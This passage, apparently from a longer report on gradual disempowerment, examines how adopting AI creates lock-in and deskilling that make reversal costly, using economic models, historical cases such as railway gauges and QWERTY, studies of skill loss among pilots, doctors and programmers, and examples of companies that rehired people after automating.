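Unlike the firms in the hundred-firm example, real firms and governments have to pay to reverse a change, and the cost tends to rise the longer they keep it. This is a case of path dependence, in which present options depend on the order of past choices. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, the width of the track. The engineer George Stephenson used 4 feet 8½ inches because he knew it from coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers have usually favoured a wider gauge, yet more than half of the world's railways now use Stephenson's.

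### Where the cost comes from

The simplest source of lock-in is equipment already paid for. In an invented example, a benefits office can pay 8 to install an AI system and 3 a year to run it, or 8 to recruit and train caseworkers and 2 a year to employ them. Over five years the system costs 23 and the caseworkers 18, so an office that starts with neither should hire people. An office that has already installed the system would pay 15 to keep it or 18 to switch, so it keeps the system. Puffert points out that this kind of lock-in lasts no longer than the equipment does. When the system needs replacing, the office faces the original choice again.

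Lock-in lasts longer if the parts of a system must fit together but wear out at different times. A railway that replaces its wheels has to buy ones that fit the existing track, and when the track wears out, it has to lay track that fits the wheels. The gauge therefore outlasts all the equipment built for it. Similarly, an office that rewrites its forms and records to suit an AI system may find that each later purchase has to suit that system too.

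People also get better at whatever they use. Most civilian nuclear reactors follow a design that engineers adapted from submarines and rushed into service during the Cold War. Engineers learned more about that design with each reactor they built, which made it the sensible choice for the next one. Other designs might have been better with as much development. If an AI system decides most claims, its developers will keep finding and fixing its faults, while nobody improves the way caseworkers decide them.

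Reversal also becomes harder as more people come to rely on compatible ways of working. A telephone is more useful to its owner when more people have one, and an office benefits from handling files the way courts, banks and landlords do. Once they have all rearranged their work around AI, an office that returns to paper files and personal interviews will have trouble dealing with them.

Sometimes the old method is no longer available. Some farmers control pests with predatory insects, but pesticide drifting over from neighbouring fields can make this impossible. A farmer who wants to go back to the insects then has to persuade the neighbours to stop the drift. An office that has closed its claims department can't simply reopen it, partly because the staff have left and their skills may have faded.

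Finally, some people come to depend on the new arrangement for their living. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects this of people who work for AI companies, service firms and infrastructure providers. Together with the companies' owners, they could become a rich and powerful bloc with an interest in keeping and enlarging the system.

These costs make it harder to change whatever arrangement is already in place. Today that is mostly human work, so the costs slow the adoption of AI. But once organisations have adopted it, the same costs discourage them from going back.

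### How an early lead becomes permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled how such advantages build up in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), a working paper that he developed into a well-known 1989 article. In the model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and each chooses one of two new technologies, A or B, and keeps it. Half of the people prefer A and half prefer B, but both groups also value a technology more when more people already use it.

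Suppose *a* people use A and *b* people use B. Someone who prefers A values A at 10 + *a* and B at 6 + *b*. Someone who prefers B values A at 6 + *a* and B at 10 + *b*. The person who prefers A will still choose B if 6 + *b* is greater than 10 + *a*, which happens when B leads by more than 4 users. From then on everyone chooses B, and B's lead can only grow. The same happens in A's favour if A gets more than 4 users ahead.

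The lead goes up and down like the score in a series of coin tosses until one technology gets 5 ahead and wins, which takes 25 users on average. Each technology starts with a 50% chance, but if the first person to arrive happens to prefer A, its chance rises to 60%. If the first three do, it rises to 80%. Even someone who knew everything about the technologies and people's tastes couldn't predict the winner without knowing the order in which people arrived.

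The model can also be used to calculate the cost of reversal. Suppose B is ahead, and a government pays each new user just enough to choose A until the two are level again.

| B's lead when the government starts | Chance that A wins if the government does nothing | Average total cost of drawing level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 5.5 |
| 4 | 10% | 13 |
| 10 | 0% | 58 |
| 50 | 0% | 1,278 |
| 100 | 0% | 5,053 |

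When the lead doubles from 50 to 100, the cost roughly quadruples, because the government has to persuade twice as many people and each of them wants about twice as much. If the government brings the lead down from 50 to 10 and then runs out of money, it has achieved almost nothing, because the next user chooses B and so does everyone after that. Arthur likewise concluded that small subsidies do not revive the losing technology and that very large ones can drive out the winner.

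This argument assumes that a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it, but some become less attractive. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads because builders use up the best dam sites, so other sources of power keep a share of the market. If heavy use of AI raised chip and electricity prices enough, those higher prices would limit lock-in in the same way. Competing technologies can also both survive if the benefits of wider use level off early.

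In this version of the model, neither technology is better for everyone, but Arthur also considered a case in which the losing technology would have been. Technology A gives its first user a benefit of 10, which rises slowly to 19 after 90 people have adopted it. Technology B gives its first user only 4, but would give 31 after 90 adoptions. Each newcomer compares the current benefits and chooses A, so no one adopts B.

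Critics answer that an owner of B who foresaw its advantages would sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. That is less likely to work for human decision-making. No company owns the practice of having caseworkers decide claims, so none can expect to profit from subsidising it through the years when it looks expensive.

### The keyboard dispute

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced it to a typewriter of the 1870s whose typebars jammed if a typist struck certain keys in quick succession. Better mechanisms soon removed most of the problem. But instructors began teaching touch typing on QWERTY machines in the late 1880s, so offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices had. Makers could change the keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily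 learn a new layout. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

David thought this was the wrong choice. In the 1930s August Dvorak had patented a layout that supposedly let people type much faster. US Navy experiments in the 1940s seemed to show that retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days.

In Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis recount how they eventually found a copy of the Navy's report at the Vermont headquarters of an organisation that promoted Dvorak's keyboard. The report used different measures for the two groups of typists, which understated the progress of those who used QWERTY. According to a later researcher, Dvorak had run the experiment himself.

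A more careful government test in the 1950s reached the opposite conclusion. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak's keyboard as they had on QWERTY. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster.

This refutes the claim that employers were ignoring an enormous and easy gain, but it does less to undermine David's account of how QWERTY won. Puffert observes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered the point about typing schools, and he reports an expert's estimate that QWERTY is still about 10% less efficient than the alternatives. Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies in which Dvorak's advantage was 2% to 6% at most.

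QWERTY was also a better design than the story of a historical accident suggests. Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, counted how often typing the text of *A Tale of Two Cities* on an 1896 Remington would strike two neighbouring typebars in a row. This happens about once every 860 words with QWERTY, compared with once every 27 words with Dvorak's layout and once every 14 with an alphabetical one. QWERTY's designers had solved a real problem well, and the layout remained in use after that problem had disappeared.

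### Harm that people could have avoided

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis sort path-dependent outcomes by whether they do harm and whether anyone could have avoided it. Some are harmless, such as a country's choice to drive on the left or the right. Others do harm that nobody could foresee. People chose well with the knowledge they had, later learned that another choice would have been better, and would now lose more by switching than they would gain. Harm is avoidable only if people knew, or could have found out, about an option that would have left them better off overall, and still didn't take it.

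Harm is a failure of correction only if it was avoidable. If nobody could have known better at the start, and the losses from switching now would outweigh the gains, then staying is not a mistake. But avoiding mistakes does not guarantee that people can reverse gradual disempowerment, because a society could make a sensible decision at every step and still reach a point where reversal is no longer worthwhile.

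Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that avoidable harm of this kind is common, because anyone who sees a better arrangement can usually profit by organising the change. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, called this reasoning circular because it assumes that markets correct their own failures. The first firm to change may lose by it, as in the hundred-firm example. David also asked why the burden of proof should fall only on those who believe the losses are large.

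Britain's coal wagons are a better example than the keyboard. Well into the twentieth century, British railways carried coal in small, outdated wagons that often belonged to the mines. According to research that Puffert reviews, modern wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24% a year on the investment. But the railways would have saved little until they had replaced most of the wagons, and the law obliged them either to carry the old ones or to compensate the owners. Lawmakers had written those rules in the nineteenth century, when it made sense to protect the owners from the railways. The wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised the coal and rail industries following the Second World War. Even this case is uncertain, because nobody has worked out whether changing the law earlier would have been worth the trouble.

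Railway gauges give more direct evidence that delay matters. By the 1870s, North American railways widely used six gauges. They settled on one soon after long-distance traffic grew, helped by companies that operated across several regions. In India and Australia, regions with different gauges had grown large before the value of a common gauge became clear, and both countries made substantial progress toward one only recently. Early builders thought they were serving local traffic and didn't foresee a national network.

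### Why politics is harder to reverse

Citizens can't opt out of a law they dislike the way customers can often switch to another product. Pierson (2000) argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that arrangements which strengthen themselves as they spread are likely to be common in politics, and that some courses of action become almost impossible to reverse. The Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson’s Path Dependence)* (2008) summarises Pierson's four reasons: politics depends on collective action, it is full of institutions, people in authority can use politics to increase their power, and political life is complex and opaque.

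All four could apply to the benefits office. Anyone who wants to restore the caseworkers must first win over a majority of the council. Courts, auditors and other agencies will have adopted rules that assume the AI system is in place. Officials who gained control over claims when the department closed can use that control to resist reopening it. And if hardship rises, voters may be unable to tell whether the AI system, the budget or the economy caused it.

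The economic historian Robert Higgs described a political ratchet, a process that moves easily in one direction but is difficult or impossible to reverse. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argued that the American government expanded during the two world wars and the Depression, and afterwards shrank only partway back. Officials had gained powers, interest groups had gained benefits, and the public had grown used to a larger state. For example, employers across the United States began withholding income tax from wages in 1943 and still do.

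Spending figures support Higgs only weakly. Federal spending rose from about 10% of national output in 1940 to more than 40% during the war, but by 1948 it was back to about 11%. Higgs thought such figures leave out much of the change, because a government can keep a power that costs little to exercise. That is a fair point, but it makes the theory harder to test, since there is no agreed way to count powers. It is also hard to know how much the government would have grown without the crises. Spending that was already growing by 2% a year would be 22% higher after a ten-year emergency, even if the emergency had no lasting effect.

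If there is such a ratchet, an emergency could speed up delegation to AI. A government that automates claims processing during a recession to clear a backlog may keep the system after the recession ends, because by then it has moved the staff elsewhere.

### Dependence on AI

The benefits office can easily reverse the change in the first month. The caseworkers are still there, the old forms still work, and the manager can switch the system off on a Friday and have people deciding claims on Monday. Five years later, the department is gone, the procedures depend on instant decisions, and the number of claims may have grown because the system can handle any number. The manager would then need to hire and train people, rewrite the procedures, and explain to applicants why they have to wait, while the system keeps running.

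The supplier can charge the office more because of this dependence. If leaving would cost the office 6 million and the contract runs for three years, the supplier can charge up to 2 million a year more than the alternative before the office would save money by leaving. Competition among AI companies reduces that margin, and AI agents that can rewrite software may make changing suppliers cheaper. But an office that can choose among five suppliers still depends on AI. Easier switching may deepen that dependence, because it removes a good reason for keeping some caseworkers.

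Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, extend this argument to whole societies. They expect that once AI sets the pace of business, people will need more AI to keep up, until nobody can separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI "without risking collapse". They compare AI to power grids, which no country can shut off without immense cost.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a scenario but give no measurements, so their scenario doesn't show how far along this path any country is. Their comparison with power grids also supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. No country could do without electricity for a month, but engineers still control the grid and can replace old power stations one at a time without cutting off the supply. A society that couldn't switch off all its AI at once might likewise be able to withdraw it from one function at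 a time. To do so, it would need another way of doing each job, and it loses that when it closes the departments that used to do the work.

People depend on hospitals and clean water because these are valuable, so difficulty in giving something up is not in itself a sign of harm. Dependence on AI becomes a danger when people can't correct how the system behaves and can't stop using it without serious disruption.

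Countries may not all become dependent in the same way. Jedlička argues that early decisions, such as whether companies publish their models and which rules governments impose on them, have lasting effects on later systems. The United States, the European Union and China have made different decisions and have very different institutions, so he expects AI to spread through them at different speeds and in different ways. He criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming a fairly uniform process.

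This variety would make correction easier. A country that kept caseworkers could show others what they had lost and help train their staff, and a country that automated early could serve as a warning. But the variety may not last, because differences between trading partners are expensive. Spain's railways use a wider gauge than France's, and this has become more costly as Spain's economy has grown closer to the rest of the European Union. Puffert estimates that conversion would cost about $5 billion, which has been enough to prevent it. Wherever railways have settled on a common gauge, they have chosen one of the earliest.

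## How skills disappear and whether they can be rebuilt

A benefits office that wants to take decisions back from an AI system needs people who can make them. Its experienced caseworkers may be out of practice, its newer staff may never have learned, or the occupation may have shrunk until nobody is left to teach the work. All three are forms of deskilling, the loss of an ability, in a person or a whole occupation, through lack of use or training. Caseworkers who are out of practice may need only practice, but newcomers need a teacher. If no teachers are left, staff have to work out the skill again themselves.

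In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation can erode the skills of industrial plant operators. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Skills also fade without use, so an experienced operator may become an inexperienced one after years of monitoring. Yet operators need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has gone wrong.

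Bainbridge added that the operators of her day had once run their plants by hand, and that automated systems were "riding on their skills". Later operators would not have those skills. In the earlier example of an AI system that decides 900 of every 1,000 claims, new caseworkers would start on the 100 hardest, without first learning on the easy ones as their older colleagues did.

### Practice that fades

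Autopilots and navigation computers have done much of airline pilots' work for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied the level of automation. The pilots still handled the controls fairly well, although only two ever practised with all the main aids off.

The pilots did much worse at the mental side of flying. When they had to navigate by radio beacons, only one of the 16 got through the arrival, the approach and an aborted landing without a significant error. The researchers also secretly disabled the system that announces instrument failures. Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but when a heading indicator drifted, only nine worked out the problem. When an altimeter lagged, twelve followed it away from their assigned altitude.

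Casner and colleagues had no scores for these pilots from before they began flying with automation, so they could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost. But they cite a 1971 experiment in which pilots were trained, then tested again after four months without flying. Those pilots still handled the controls well, but their memory for procedures and their sense of the aircraft's position had deteriorated. Deciding a benefits claim is almost entirely mental work, so caseworkers may lose their skill in the same way.

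The best-known evidence on AI and skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to point out possible growths. The clinics used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare the same 19 doctors' unaided work before and after it arrived. These doctors had an average of more than 27 years' experience. The share of unaided examinations in which they found at least one adenoma or cancer fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% of 795 in the three months before to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

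Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose by nearly three quarters. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so they could not check whether the doctors were hurrying. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) relays another objection, that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly. This is convincing for advanced adenomas, which matter most to patients and did not fall at all. It is weaker for adenomas per examination, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43, also about a fifth, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

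A Norwegian trial was better suited to finding a lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate after it was removed was 36.3%, which did not differ significantly from their starting rate after adjustment for differences between patients.

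Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. They may have become less attentive for a while without losing any skill, in which case the effect could disappear once the AI is gone. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which deals with medical training, says that a skill someone once had is the simplest kind to recover, at least in principle, because the person can start practicing it again. But the Norwegian doctors used AI for months, not decades, and kept doing colonoscopies throughout. Caseworkers whose office had fully automated claims would get no such practice.

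### Newcomers who never learn

In Shen and Tamkin (2026), *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 52 mostly junior programmers wrote two short programs using a software library that was new to them. The researchers gave a random half of them an AI assistant. Those with the assistant did not finish significantly faster, and on a later quiz without AI they averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. According to Anthropic's own account of the experiment, the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI system's work.

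The four programmers who let the assistant do everything averaged 39%, while the seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65% and took two and a half minutes longer. The groups were tiny and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those in the second group may already have been better programmers.

Larger experiments also found harm. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues had people solve fraction problems for about ten minutes, with or without AI, and then removed the AI without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, with 585 people, those who had been given AI solved an average of 71% of three further problems, compared with 77% for those who had not. People who had mainly asked the AI for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who had asked for hints did about as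 well as people who never had AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students, in which AI raised mathematics practice scores by 48% but lowered unaided exam scores by 17%. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a version of the AI designed to support learning largely removed the harm.

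Two other trials found no loss in unaided performance after people used AI, and some gain. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 Argentine adults a business problem to solve. Those who had used AI did no worse on follow-up questions without it, and the less educated among them did slightly better.

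How people used the time and effort AI saved probably explains much of the difference. Contractor and Reyes's students all had the same time to study, and those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and looking things up. Liu and colleagues' participants got the same pay whether or not their answers were right, so they had little reason to do more than collect answers. In the Argentine experiment, people who relied heavily on AI did well on the follow-up only if they had also worked hard at the task. Employers usually want saved time to go into producing more, which suggests that workplaces will often resemble the less favourable experiments.

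These results don't show what happens over a career. Most of the trials tested people within minutes, and Contractor and Reyes tested them after a week, but a caseworker may need years to become good at the job. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use at work mostly show how people apply skills they already have, and contain little about whether newcomers are learning them.

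Newcomers also can't learn a job if nobody hires them to do it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, and found that since generative AI came into wide use, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to it had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), found a similar decline in junior jobs at firms that adopted AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer people.

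Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired heavily before that, so AI may not be the main cause. The decline is also far from a complete halt in hiring. If an occupation of 40,000 people permanently hired 13% fewer, it would shrink to 34,800 over the length of a full career and still have plenty of people to teach newcomers.

### An occupation without teachers

A complete halt in hiring would be far more damaging. In a hypothetical occupation of 40,000 people, careers last 40 years and members are spread evenly across career stages, so 1,000 retire each year. If hiring stops, 20,000 people remain after 20 years and 5,000 after 35. Each expert can train one successor in four years, so the number of experts can double in that time. Returning to 40,000 takes one doubling, or four years, from 20,000 and three doublings, or twelve years, from 5,000.

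That is too optimistic, because the remaining experts keep retiring. After 35 years without hiring, all of them are within five years of retirement, and only 1,000 will stay long enough to finish training anyone. The last column of the table accounts for this.

| Years without hiring | Experts left | Years to rebuild if nobody retires | Years to rebuild with retirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30,000 | 4 | 4 |
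| 20 | 20,000 | 4 | 8 |
| 30 | 10,000 | 8 | 16 |
| 35 | 5,000 | 12 | 28 |
| 36 | 4,000 | 16 | never |

After 36 years the occupation still has 4,000 experts, but none has more than four years left. A government that counted the experts would see a small decline from the year before, even though they had just lost the chance to pass on their skill. If they had also spent those decades watching an AI system do the work, many would have become unfit to teach long before year 36.

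Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that documents are often not enough to pass on a skill once its last teachers are gone. They interviewed American weapons designers, who had computer programs for predicting how a bomb would behave but needed years of experience to judge how far to trust the programs. MacKenzie and Spinardi called such judgment tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working with others and can't fully write down. They argued that if a generation passed without anyone designing bombs, a state that wanted them again would have to reinvent them to some degree.

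Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union still took four years after the war to test its own. British scientists had worked on the American project, yet Britain didn't test a bomb until 1952. Shortages of money and uranium explain some of the delay, so these cases are only weak evidence that a lack of tacit knowledge slowed the two countries down. Both eventually succeeded, which suggests that losing tacit knowledge usually makes recovery slow and expensive rather than impossible.

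The United States later had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a secret material used in some nuclear warheads. It had stopped making the material by the end of the 1980s. When it needed more to refurbish those warheads in the 2000s, it had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the problems with Fogbank had cost $69 million and delayed the refurbishment by at least a year.

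Better records might not have prevented this. According to an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, engineers followed the old process as closely as they could, but the material came out wrong. They eventually discovered that the material depended on an impurity in one of the original ingredients, and that modern cleaning removed it. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down or told anyone.

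The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) proposed that whole societies can lose skills in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. In Henrich's model, each of *N* learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, typically by an amount *α*, but they vary, with a spread *β*, and a few are better. The group's average skill then changes in each generation by

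−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill declines if the number of learners, *N*, is smaller than e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577). If *α* is 7 times *β*, the group needs about 600 learners to maintain the skill, and if *α* is 9 times *β*, it needs about 4,500. A complicated skill can therefore decline while many people still practise it.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Its people had once made bone tools and eaten fish but had stopped long before Europeans arrived, and their tools were simpler than those on the mainland. Henrich attributed this to a small, isolated population. Dwight Read (2006) argued that hunter-gatherers' tools depend mainly on their environment, and other critics suggested that Tasmanians gave up fishing because hunting was more worthwhile. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*,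 by Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016), disputes both the model's assumptions and the evidence for it. Tasmania is therefore a doubtful example of forgetting. The model also fits modern occupations poorly, because learners can now study recordings of experts they have never met.

### Whether people need the skill, and how they could keep it

Most lost skills are no cause for regret. Most drivers can't look after a horse and don't need to, and commercial flying became much safer during the decades when airlines automated the cockpit. If an AI system decides claims better than caseworkers ever did, the office may be right to let their skill go. But somebody still has to be able to tell whether the system's decisions are better. An office that can no longer decide claims itself may also be unable to recognise a wrong decision, so it should be surer of the system before it lets the skill go.

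Records and AI tutors could make relearning much faster. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft software developers. Respondents described writing down knowledge they used to keep in their heads, because AI agents need it as instructions. Those notes could later help human beginners. If an AI tutor cut training in the workforce example from four years to two, rebuilding after 35 years without hiring would take 10 years instead of 28.

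AI tutors help most with rebuilding skills when people want to replace an AI system for reasons other than its mistakes, such as its price. If an office wants its staff to handle claims again because the system misjudges disabled applicants, a tutor built on the same model may teach new caseworkers the same misjudgment. They would need old case files or experienced people to detect it.

The safest course is to keep some people in practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or using simulators where that was impractical. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because they give operators the least experience. Organisations can also revive training they have dropped, as the US Navy did with navigation by the stars.

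In the workforce example, continuing to hire a small number of people makes the occupation much easier to rebuild. If it hires 100 people a year instead of none, it eventually settles at 4,000 members, the same number that would remain after 36 years without hiring. But with continued hiring, the members are of all ages, so they can rebuild the occupation in 16 years.

Each employer has a reason to let others pay to maintain these skills, since having staff practise by hand costs more than using a system that has already done the work. Aviation regulators address this by requiring the same minimum practice of everyone. Under American rules, pilots can't fly on instruments if they have gone more than six months without practice.

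A minimum number of practice hours is not enough if people practise the wrong things. In the simulator, pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training handled the failures no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. A benefits office could make the same mistake by giving its caseworkers only easy claims. A random sample that included hard claims would be better practice, and comparing the caseworkers' decisions with the system's would let the office check both regularly.

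## When firms and governments brought people back

The most direct evidence on whether people can correct automation that goes wrong comes from organisations that have taken work back from machines. Some acted much faster than others. The British government dropped an exam-grading algorithm four days after students saw their results, whereas the Australian government kept demanding unlawful debts for almost three years after people began to complain publicly.

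### Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, gave much of its customer service to a chatbot in early 2024. The chatbot soon handled two thirds of the company's chats, which Klarna described as the work of 700 full-time agents (Fortune, 2024). In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). An analyst told the trade publication CX Dive that customers had complained that the chatbot gave generic answers and could not deal with complicated questions. Yet Klarna claimed no drop in satisfaction in its earnings report for the first quarter of 2025. The company's measure may have missed the problem, or the problem may have been limited to harder questions.

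Klarna brought people back for customers with difficult problems, but a spokesperson said it had directly hired only a "small number" of skilled people, as Hong (2026) reports in *‘AI rebounding’*. The chatbot still handled two thirds of enquiries, and by November 2025 it was doing the work of 853 agents, 22% more than at the start of the year. Klarna's quarterly spending on customer service and operations had risen from $42 million to $50 million in a year, but it had 32% more users, so the cost per user had fallen by about 10%. Over a longer period, Klarna had halved its workforce by not replacing people who left, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half*.

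The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed course much faster. In July 2025 it announced 90 job cuts, 45 of them in customer service, where a new AI voice bot was sorting incoming calls, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank expected the bot to save 2,000 calls a week, but calls increased (The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’* (2025)). Staff told their union that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. When the bank would not release its call figures, the union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal (the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*).

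About four weeks after the announcement, the bank said that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). It apologised and let the 45 employees stay, change jobs or leave with a payment. The employees who stood to lose their jobs were answering the extra calls, so they knew that the bank was wrong. They also still worked there and had a union and access to a tribunal.

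After correcting one miscalculation about call volumes, the bank went on to cut many more jobs. By September 2026 the union had counted more than 1,000 cuts that year, although the bank said that over 500 of the people affected had moved to other roles (Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts*, 2026). Australia's four largest banks have cut or planned to cut about 6,000 jobs since September 2025 (The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts*, 2026). Some of that work is going abroad, so AI accounts for only part of the total.

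### Cars and hamburgers

Ford took years to fix its quality problems. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company had relied more and more on automated quality checks, and that by mid-2024 recalls were costing it $4.8 billion a year. An executive admitted that Ford had mistakenly thought giving its design requirements to an AI system would produce good cars. Over three years it hired 350 veteran engineers, some former employees and others from suppliers. They now train younger staff, look for faults before a part reaches the factory, and reprogram the AI tools.

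Between 2025 and 2026, Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality (SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*). The survey covers only the first three months of ownership, and Ford remains the most recalled carmaker in America. Some of its most experienced engineers had left before anyone used their knowledge to train its AI systems, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*. Ford could still find enough other experienced engineers, partly because its suppliers had kept employing them. It also kept its AI, and uses more than 1,000 cameras to inspect vehicles in 33 plants.

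Tesla noticed its mistake sooner, because it kept missing its production targets for the Model 3. In April 2018 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that excessive automation had been a mistake and that "Humans are underrated." Tesla tore out a complicated network of conveyor belts and set up an extra assembly line in a tent, where people did more of the work by hand. By the end of June it had reached its target of 5,000 cars a week. Tesla has not given up on automation, and has since been developing a humanoid robot for factory work.

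McDonald's began testing automated ordering with IBM in 2021 and eventually used it at more than 100 American drive-throughs. Customers posted videos of the system's mistakes, including an order of ice cream with bacon. The company ended the test in July 2024 but said it still expected voice ordering to be part of its future. Its restaurants could return to human order-takers at once because staff were already there, cooking and handing out food.

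Toyota brought back manual work without a comparable breakdown. By 2014 it had set up about 100 workspaces in Japan where employees made parts by hand, including crankshafts hammered from hot metal. Managers worried that people who only tended machines would no longer know how to improve them. What the workers learned helped Toyota shorten the automated crankshaft line and waste less metal. But Toyota limited the manual work and left most production to robots.

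### How common rehiring is

Surveys suggest that many employers regret replacing people with AI, but the most striking figure is hard to believe. SHL, a company that sells assessments of job candidates and employees, reported that 19.1% of American workers said their employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them to return. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) describes an online survey of 1,029 employed Americans. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so 19.1% would be about 30 million people. Yet the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted only about 176,000 announced job cuts that American employers attributed to AI from January 2025 to October 2026. Employers don't announce every cut or always give the true reason, but they are unlikely to have hidden more than 99% of the cuts they made because of AI. Some respondents may have counted a change of duties as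 being replaced.

A more plausible survey, by the recruitment firm Robert Half, found that 32% of American hiring managers whose organisations had cut positions because of AI later brought back the same or similar roles. The most common reason, given by 40% of that group, was that the work needed knowledge of the organisation or context that AI could not replace. Another 39% cited growing business, which has little to do with faults in the AI. EMARKETER's *AI rehiring trend reinforces the value of human oversight for brands* gives the 32% as a share of all hiring managers, which would make such reversals much more common.

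Careerminds, which helps employers manage layoffs, surveyed 600 human-resources professionals in February 2026. Among organisations that had made AI-led layoffs, about a third had rehired for a quarter to half of the roles they cut, and slightly more had rehired for over half (HRD's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*). But personnel data on 2.4 million employees at 142 companies show that only about 5.3% of people laid off for any reason return to the same employer (Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking*, 2025).

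Both findings could be right if firms often refill a role with somebody else. In *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, Stan (2026) reports that the research firm Forrester expects employers to quietly reverse half of their AI layoffs by hiring abroad or at lower pay. That is a forecast, but it shows that a firm can restore human work without restoring its former workers' bargaining power. In SHL's survey, 51% of those asked back wanted a substantial pay rise, and 42% wanted written guarantees of job security. Whether they can get these depends on how easily the employer can find someone cheaper.

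Meanwhile, American employers attributed 121,401 announced job cuts to AI in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025.

### Grades, debts and benefits

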